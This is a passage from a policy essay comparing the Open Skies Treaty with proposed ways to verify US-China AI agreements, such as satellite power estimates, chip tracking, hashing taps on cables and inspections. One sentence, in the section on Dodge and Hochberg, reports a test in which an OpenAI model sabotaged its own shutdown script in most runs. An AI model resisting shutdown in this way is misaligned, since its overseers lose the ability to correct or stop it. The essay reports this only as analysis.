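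The method is not usually that accurate. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so the true figure behind an estimate of 170 megawatts could easily be anywhere from 120 to 240. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had mistaken another kind of cooling unit for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

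### Which buildings are running?

A site's fans show how much heat it could remove, but not how much it is removing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, looks for signs of activity. Turning fans leave coloured smears in some satellite pictures, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the profile did not count it as fully running. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

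Infrared pictures should make this easier. They could show which cooling units were giving off heat, and perhaps which halls and transformers were warm. The treaty allowed infrared resolution as fine as 50 centimetres, several times sharper than the 3.5 metres of HotSat-2, a commercial heat-imaging satellite launched in March 2026. But the Federation of American Scientists still lists heat pictures of data centers as a subject for future research, and by 2020 treaty members had certified only ordinary cameras for their flights.

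The treaty's notice periods would also undermine heat images more than photographs of buildings. An operator could not hide a row of cooling towers in 72 hours, but it could save a half-trained model, pause the work and resume it after the aircraft had left. It could also run harmless calculations to make an idle hall look busy. A heat image would therefore be good evidence of how much power a site was using during the flight, but weaker evidence of how much it normally used.

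### What a roof hides

An analyst needs to know which chips a site uses to estimate its computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for computers and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that the chips are Huawei's, based on who owns the site and when it opened. If they were H100s, the same power could run well over 100,000. The estimate also relies on a report that only about 76% of the rack space in the area is occupied, which photographs of the roofs could not show.

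Ownership can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site, estimated at 221 megawatts, where ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. American AI companies often rent computers from other firms under secret terms, so one building may serve several of them.

The biggest gap in what photographs could show is what a rival's computers are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or work on medical research, and the cooling towers look the same in each case. A photograph of a data center shows that somebody has a lot of computing power, but it doesn't show what the computing is for as clearly as a photograph of a tank shows a weapon.

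Observers can miss small sites too, because companies can put them in ordinary office or industrial buildings, where they have few distinctive features. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests ways to hide a larger site, such as building it underground, placing it inside a power plant or pumping its waste heat into a large body of water.

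### What would flights add to satellites?

Flights would add fairly little at a site whose location both sides know. Commercial satellites already show most of the equipment, and they can return every few weeks without permission. Aircraft would provide somewhat sharper pictures, much sharper thermal images, and a shared copy that neither government could easily call fake.

Neither satellite pictures nor observation flights are very good at finding unknown sites. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news, permits or company announcements before it buys pictures. In December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. A flight might come across a new site by chance, but the crew would photograph only the strip along their route.

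### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a country that declares its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. Another government or an international body then has to answer four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centers also do undeclared work?
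- Does the country have data centers that it has not declared?

Overhead pictures help mainly with the last question, but that is still valuable because a government that cheats will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If devices inside declared sites would catch 95% of violations there, but the other side would find a hidden site only 40% of the time, the government would build a hidden site, and the stronger checks at declared sites would not stop it.

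Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself. They treat satellite pictures only as a less robust supplement to the six, and aerial pictures would presumably have the same role. Several layers depend on inspections, though inspections are not a separate layer. Inspectors might, for example, check that chips have not been moved to an undeclared site or look for signs of tampering.

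| Layer | What the observer receives | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Chips secure enough to trust; existing features are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Suitable taps, and a way to confirm that the chips did only the declared work |
| Sensors around the chips | Measurements such as power use | Tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for faked work |
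| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Evidence that staff would come forward |
| Interviews | Answers that investigators can check for contradictions | Evidence that they would expose a practised liar |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | A way for other countries to confirm it |

Verification at the sensor layer involves much more than taking a photograph. A company might declare that 10,000 chips spent two months training a certain model. Computers that both sides trust would repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched. Power meters would show roughly how much computing the chips had done in total. If the declared training accounted for only 70% of that computing, the inspectors would ask about the rest.

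Governments could start interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly soon, because these need no new technology. They might work well in a project that needs hundreds of cooperative engineers, but badly in one with a few loyal ones. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In early work, the UK government's AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to trial confidential model tests with the AI company Anthropic.

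### Simple devices and a jointly checked data center

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report also published in July 2025. They expect outside observation to show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as investment in chips and power, but not the details of its computing. One scheme they propose for checking those details has two parts.

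Each data center would contain verification hardware built for a single job, such as recording the traffic between chips. An AI chip can run almost any program, so it is very hard for a rival to be sure what the chip is doing. A single-purpose device gives both governments much less to examine.

The records would go to a mutually verified data center, where both sides had checked the equipment and software. Computers there could compare the records with the declared work and test whether a model broke the rules. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a lot of information can enter the trusted computers but very little can leave. The observing government might receive only "compliant" or "not compliant", whereas an Open Skies member receives the complete images.

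Nobody has built such a system. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort, or in 2030 if the work had started when they published. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so the devices would have to go into small sites as well. Spreading training across small sites would also make overhead pictures less useful.

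*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from 2026, proposes equipment that governments could add to existing data centers. It does not address hidden data centers, though it calls them a very important problem. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post that credits the proposal to Cankaya, stresses that many parts of the proposal "still need extensive work".

### Tracking every large group of chips

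The strictest of these plans is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, AI that is better than people at all intellectual tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The largest training runs of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations, according to Wasil and colleagues.

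To enforce this, the coalition would first find the chips. A few companies make most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Finding chips already sold would be harder and require sales records, mandatory reports, power data, intelligence and surprise inspections. Owners would then have to use a monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025).

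Sixteen H100s fit in a rack or two, and no aircraft could find them. Horinger has about 5,000 times as much computing capacity, but pictures of it would not reveal much either. If all its chips worked on one training run at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under five hours, while the 16 H100s would need about two and a half years. An observer of a large site would therefore need almost continuous information about what it was computing, which a few flights a year could not provide.

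Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The inspectors would first check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They could visit less often once engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring features inside the chips, but those are not ready.

Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, a more optimistic view than the Oxford estimate. Inspectors who can stay beside the chips need less new technology, so the two views don't quite conflict. But the plan requires far more access than Open Skies did, and its proponents accept that the political will for it does not exist.

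### Proposals and talks in 2026

Researchers who use arms control as a model have mostly stopped relying on occasional visits. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and proposed an international organization that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of rented computers. Inspectors would visit sites routinely or when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

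This is very different from Open Skies, whose members observed one another directly. In the researchers' data, countries observe each other directly in 95% of arrangements in two-country treaties, while almost half of the arrangements in larger treaties use inspectors from an institution. An agreement between only the United States and China might therefore look more like Open Skies than the researchers' proposal does.

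The United States and China are talking about AI, but apparently not about observing data centers. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Later that month the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help in an emergency, but each government would learn only what the other chose to report.

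They planned the next round of dialogue for November. In Shenzhen that month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would also be harder to check than a limit on data centers, since Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of work.

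## Would observing AI infrastructure cause the same dispute over unequal gains?

If the United States and China copied the Open Skies rules for their data centers, they would probably have the same argument. Equal rights to inspect would not give both sides equally useful information, and the country ahead in AI could lose more than either side lost through aerial photographs. Devices that reveal much less than a photograph could reduce the problem, but nobody has shown that they would work against a determined government. They also wouldn't give a country that expects to win the AI race a reason to take part.

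### Why the gains would be unequal

A country with more computing power has more sites to open, so its rival has more to inspect, but what the rival gains also depends on how much is already public. American companies announce many of their data centers, and local permits often describe the power supply and cooling, so Chinese analysts can learn a lot without visiting. The Americans would therefore probably learn more than the Chinese from site visits about where the computing power is, much as Bush expected to learn more than the Soviets from observation flights. Chinese companies are often more open about the models themselves. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download, while the leading American companies keep the files of their best models secret.

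The leader also has more secrets to lose. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China is behind in both advanced models and the hardware to run them. If so, an inspector who saw how an American company connects its chips or organizes its training could help Chinese companies catch up, while a similar discovery in China might teach American companies little.

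A similar dispute arose when governments negotiated nuclear inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that countries leading an industry seemed especially worried that inspectors would steal its secrets. Japan pressed for unusually strict rules against disclosure, and the major uranium and thorium producers opposed inspections of mining and ore processing.

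Skill at analyzing data might instead favour the country that leads in AI. Daley points out that even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. The country with the best AI could probably find more of these patterns. American officials complained about Russia's digital processing under Open Skies, but under an AI agreement China might have more grounds for that complaint. Each government could then believe, with some reason, that the other was getting the better deal.

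### An example with ten sites and three

Suppose State A has ten covered sites and State B has three (all numbers in this example are invented). A violation is a secret training run that lasts three months at one site. Inspectors visit at random times of the year and always notice a run if one is under way when they arrive.

| | Equal visits per state (6 each) | Equal visits per site (2 each) |
|---|---|---|
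| Visits to A's sites in a year | 6 | 20 |
| Visits to B's sites in a year | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of catching a run at one of A's sites | 15% | 44% |
| Chance of catching a run at one of B's sites | 44% | 44% |

With six visits per state, B's inspectors can visit only six of A's ten sites, once each. They have a 60% chance of choosing the right site and a 25% chance of coming in the right three months, so their chance of observing the run is 15%. A's inspectors can visit each of B's sites twice, so the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. State A could therefore cheat with much less risk, although both states have the same number of visits.

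Equal visits per site remove that advantage, but B's inspectors would make 20 visits while A's would make six. A could then complain about how many visits it hosted, as Russia did about flights. If the states agreed on 20 visits each, each of B's three sites would get nearly seven visits a year, and the chance of catching a run there would rise to about 85%. No arrangement in this example can make the number of visits, the chance of detection and the amount learned all equal.

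In an agreement between only two countries, the outcome would depend entirely on the equal rights that Open Skies gave each pair of members, so the country with more sites would benefit.

Counting by site is better for checking a limit because it leaves no easy site to cheat at. But it would give A a reason to merge ten sites into three. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather AI chips into declared facilities to make them easier to monitor. Visits would then have to depend on the number of chips, and the two sides would first have to agree on that number. A would still be showing its rival more equipment, so the two sides would need to limit what each visit reveals.

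### Which Open Skies rules would help?

For each main rule, the table gives the nearest AI counterpart and a judgment on whether a similar arrangement would have prevented the Open Skies disputes of 2014–2021.

| Open Skies rule | Counterpart for data centers | Would it have prevented the disputes? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | A minimum number of checks at every site | No. Russia already owed other members full coverage of Kaliningrad |
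| Capped sensors | Devices that release only a small, fixed amount of information | Partly. Less detail might have eased the targeting complaint, but would have made the flights less useful |
| Equipment on sale to all members | Simple devices that both sides can buy and take apart | No. Russia's digital cameras already had to meet this rule |
| Shared copies | The same report for both sides, with the underlying records kept in a joint facility | Only the dispute over passing pictures to Washington |
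| Host crew aboard | Host engineers who escort inspectors and check their equipment | No. The main complaints were not about hidden equipment |
| Consensus commission | A joint commission with deadlines and agreed penalties | Perhaps some of them, if members had accepted the penalties |

The biggest improvement would be in the sensors, because a device in a data center could release far less information than a camera, which records everything in front of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a data center. The taps would turn the data into short fingerprints called hashes. Changing the data changes its hash, but nobody can practically work out the data from the hash.

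An auditor could later ask for the data behind a particular hash. The operator would send the data to a facility designed to keep it private, where computers could confirm that it matched the hash and look for violations. It is as if an Open Skies crew had flown home with sealed film and could ask to develop only certain frames, in a laboratory both countries had checked.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the equipment so that neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The taps would use passive fibre splitters, which divide the light in a cable. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A device that could resist a hostile intelligence service would presumably take much longer.

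This approach would not have worked for Open Skies, because governments wanted to see where troops were, which a hash of a photograph cannot show. The parties to an AI agreement can check something narrower, such as whether a site carried out an undeclared training run.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* suggests that simple, familiar equipment would also be more reassuring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of data center entrances to stop anyone secretly removing chips, and estimates that this would be feasible in less than two years. It also proposes that inspectors install their own security cameras, pointed at the chips. But a camera that can show someone removing a chip might also show how the engineers have arranged the others.

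Host supervision is easier to copy. According to Baker, host officials at nuclear inspections check the inspectors' equipment when it arrives and escort them throughout the visit, and video cameras do not send live pictures out of the facility. Open Skies crews accepted similar supervision, and it seems to have worked.

The commission would need the largest change. Daley imagines a technical secretariat, run by both countries, to compare records and request access when something looked wrong. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. If the Open Skies members had agreed on a penalty for shortening flights, the United States might not have had to improvise one over Hawaii. But someone would still have had to decide that Russia was at fault, and Russia would hardly have given an outside body that power. A two-country commission would at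 least have no third member that could hold up its work, as Georgia held up everyone's flights.

### Passing data to allies and keeping it for later

After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, the remaining members argued about whether its allies could give it their pictures. An AI agreement could avoid some of this dispute by listing who may receive the records and what happens to those records if a country leaves. But no government can easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a file.

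It would be safer not to hand over the records at all, because an observing party that holds only hashes has little to pass on. But allies would receive little too. Japan or Britain would have to rely on an American statement that China was complying. Estonia and other small countries avoided a similar dependence by flying their own missions.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes that an international inspection agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could share its findings freely, but it could not inspect China. It would resemble today's Open Skies Treaty, whose members mostly fly over friendly countries.

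Stored data is a harder problem, because even very short answers reveal more as they accumulate. Suppose each government reports every month whether any of its companies trained a model above an agreed size. After two years, its rival has 24 answers. Analysts could compare them with product releases, job advertisements and electricity use to estimate how long a company takes to turn a trained model into a product, and might then predict the next release. Better software in 2030 could extract more from the same answers.

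AI secrets may lose their value faster than photographs of ports, because ports stay in place and a training method from 2026 might be of little use by 2030. But data centers don't move either, and a rival could use a list of their locations to choose targets. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country might attack its rival's data centers if it expected the rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI.

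However, satellites and permits already reveal where the largest sites are. Baker also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more dangerous.

### Daley's loop of secrecy and doubt

Daley begins with the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political decisions about how much doubt to accept, rather than the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only ones that needed such inspections.

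Daley considers an AI agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare every large training run in advance. A country that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which politicians in the other country use to demand more access. More access makes the first country more afraid of spying. Better analysis software can make this worse, because it finds both more violations and more secrets.

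Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and that the observed party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. This goes further than the Open Skies controls, which covered only the camera.

Filterability may be impossible, and Daley admits that it "remains conjecture" against a hostile state. Researchers have so far measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley proposes that both countries test equipment together, including how someone might cheat, before they take firm negotiating positions. A group of scientists similarly tested ideas for monitoring a nuclear test ban long before governments agreed on one. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing.

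Open Skies fits this loop only in part. Russia's restriction over Kaliningrad created doubt, and the United States responded with restrictions of its own. But doubt never led the Americans to demand sharper cameras or more flights, and many of them decided they no longer needed the flights at all. An AI agreement could end the same way if the leading country loses interest, and Daley expects a country with a large and lasting lead to have no reason to join.

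### Is winning better than mutual restraint?

Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is possible, at least for superintelligence. They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other is racing. Their example uses these scores:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

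(The printed version swaps the 0 and the 2, but their explanation requires this order.)

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification can be far from perfect and still good enough.

The result depends heavily on the 2, which is the value of winning the race alone. If winning is worth *W*, holding back is better only when

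*p* ≥ 1 ÷ (11 − *W*)

When *W* is 9, a country needs to be 50% confident that its rival won't race before it will hold back itself. No amount of confidence is enough once *W* exceeds 10, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does.

Katzke and Futerman give three reasons to think that winning a race to superintelligence is worth little. The rival might start a war before the winner finished. The winner might lose control of its superintelligence. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman address people who already believe that superintelligence would bring decisive military power. Someone who expects slower and more ordinary progress can reject the argument, but also has less reason to race.

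Dodge and Hochberg put a much higher value on winning. They write that going as fast as possible is the only plausible way to stay ahead of America's adversaries. They also mention a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. They don't explain how a faster race would make such behaviour less dangerous.

One of their three relevant arguments against AI arms control is that China would cheat while American courts and companies obeyed. They compare this with Germany after the First World War, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences even though other governments knew. Open Skies gives this argument some support, because Russia kept its Kaliningrad limit in place for six years even though everyone knew about it. Daley gives the best reply, which is that the parties should agree beforehand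 on penalties, such as more inspections or a loss of market access, though they might not impose them.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. This is a strong objection to limiting training, since the leader gives up more. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that only requires each side to declare its large training runs, because the leader can continue at full speed. The leader would still reveal more, but it would also learn sooner if its rival began to catch up.

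Finally, they call meaningful verification "almost impossible". The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. That is right about how people use models, but a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power for weeks or months. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls, including on chips already sold. If nobody can keep track of chips, those controls will fail too. Their evidence of smuggling is therefore a problem for their own policy as well as for a treaty. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, with their editing, which doesn't make it wrong.)

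Katzke and Futerman accept part of this. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are too similar and too widespread. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that governments had almost never reached agreements on those with both features. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Inspectors need a lot of access to tell military uses from civilian ones, and that access exposes too much other information.

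Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centers. They suggest keeping these data centers separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. But the companies training the most powerful models also sell them to the public, and a site training a dangerous model might look just like one training the next commercial chatbot. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with fewer chips.

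The American government has so far avoided the problem by agreeing to share information without allowing inspections. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries expect to exchange methods for testing models before release, but that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends staying with this kind of technical exchange. Such an exchange gives neither side much reason to complain about unequal gains.

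### What nuclear inspectors managed to do

Baker, who later led the work on six layers of verification, is cautiously optimistic. He looked at agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each type of agreement had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems missed a lot. In Iraq, a secret weapons programme operated in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. After it was discovered in 1991, governments gave inspectors wider powers.

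Baker concludes that governments should start with a limited system for AI that they can strengthen later, and should develop ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. Missile inspections under New START did something similar. The host country put a soft cover over the warheads so that American or Russian inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Nuclear negotiators also faced unequal gains. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their power industries at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear-armed countries eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States could make a similar offer by opening some American data centers first. But the nuclear powers did not offer their weapons factories, and China would most want to see the data centers that train the most advanced models.

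The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out many of these inspections, reported that nobody had substantiated a leak of its confidential inspection data since 1970. This is encouraging, though a spy would try not to leave evidence. Open Skies had no such neutral agency, and its members gave the pictures directly to one another.

Some agreements collapsed despite intensive verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. Open Skies scored about 36, above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty scored about 54 and collapsed a year before the United States left Open Skies. The scores depend on how much weight the researchers gave each feature, but on this measure weak verification does not explain the collapse of Open Skies.

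Wan and colleagues attribute the strongest systems to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had similar reasons and power to demand access. This explanation fits the American and Soviet treaties well, but not the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which they scored fourth highest, because Iran had no right to inspect American facilities. Iran accepted unequal access in exchange for relief from sanctions. A country leading in AI might also accept unequal access in exchange for something else, but it is hard to say what China could offer that would be worth as much.

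### Where data centers differ from military bases

An Open Skies crew could photograph a factory roof without the owner's permission, but inspectors in an American data center would be entering private property, perhaps with many customers' computers inside. Congress might have to pass a law to let them in, and companies could lobby against it. Baker and colleagues also suggest using private documents from suppliers of data center equipment to find hidden sites, so even more companies would risk exposing their secrets.

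Theft would also be a much more serious risk than it was with aerial photography, because anyone who copies a model's files has a working copy of the model. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival could close much of a technological gap this way at very little cost. Even a small chance that monitoring equipment could be used to steal the files might outweigh everything the leader could learn from inspections. This is one reason Cankaya and colleagues also designed a gateway to block hidden signals in the data leaving a site.

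AI changes faster than aerial photography did. Open Skies members took four years to approve digital cameras. In that time, better training methods could let a company build a model the agreement was meant to prevent without exceeding its limit on computing power. Daley adds that some models become more capable when they use more computing power to answer a question, without any new training. Negotiators would need to revise the rules often, and each revision would give both sides another chance to argue about who was gaining more.

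Open Skies only let countries observe each other, while many proposed AI agreements would also limit what they may do. These limits could make unequal gains easier to accept, because the leading country's rival would accept restrictions in return for the leader opening its sites. They would also make mistakes more serious, because evidence of an undeclared training run would amount to an accusation of cheating, and the accused government would have a strong reason to dispute the reliability of the equipment that produced it.

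Limits on research would be even harder to check evenly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that research needs relatively few chips and leaves little else for an observer to see. Investigators would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and financial records, and it would probably be easier to get people to talk in California than in Beijing.
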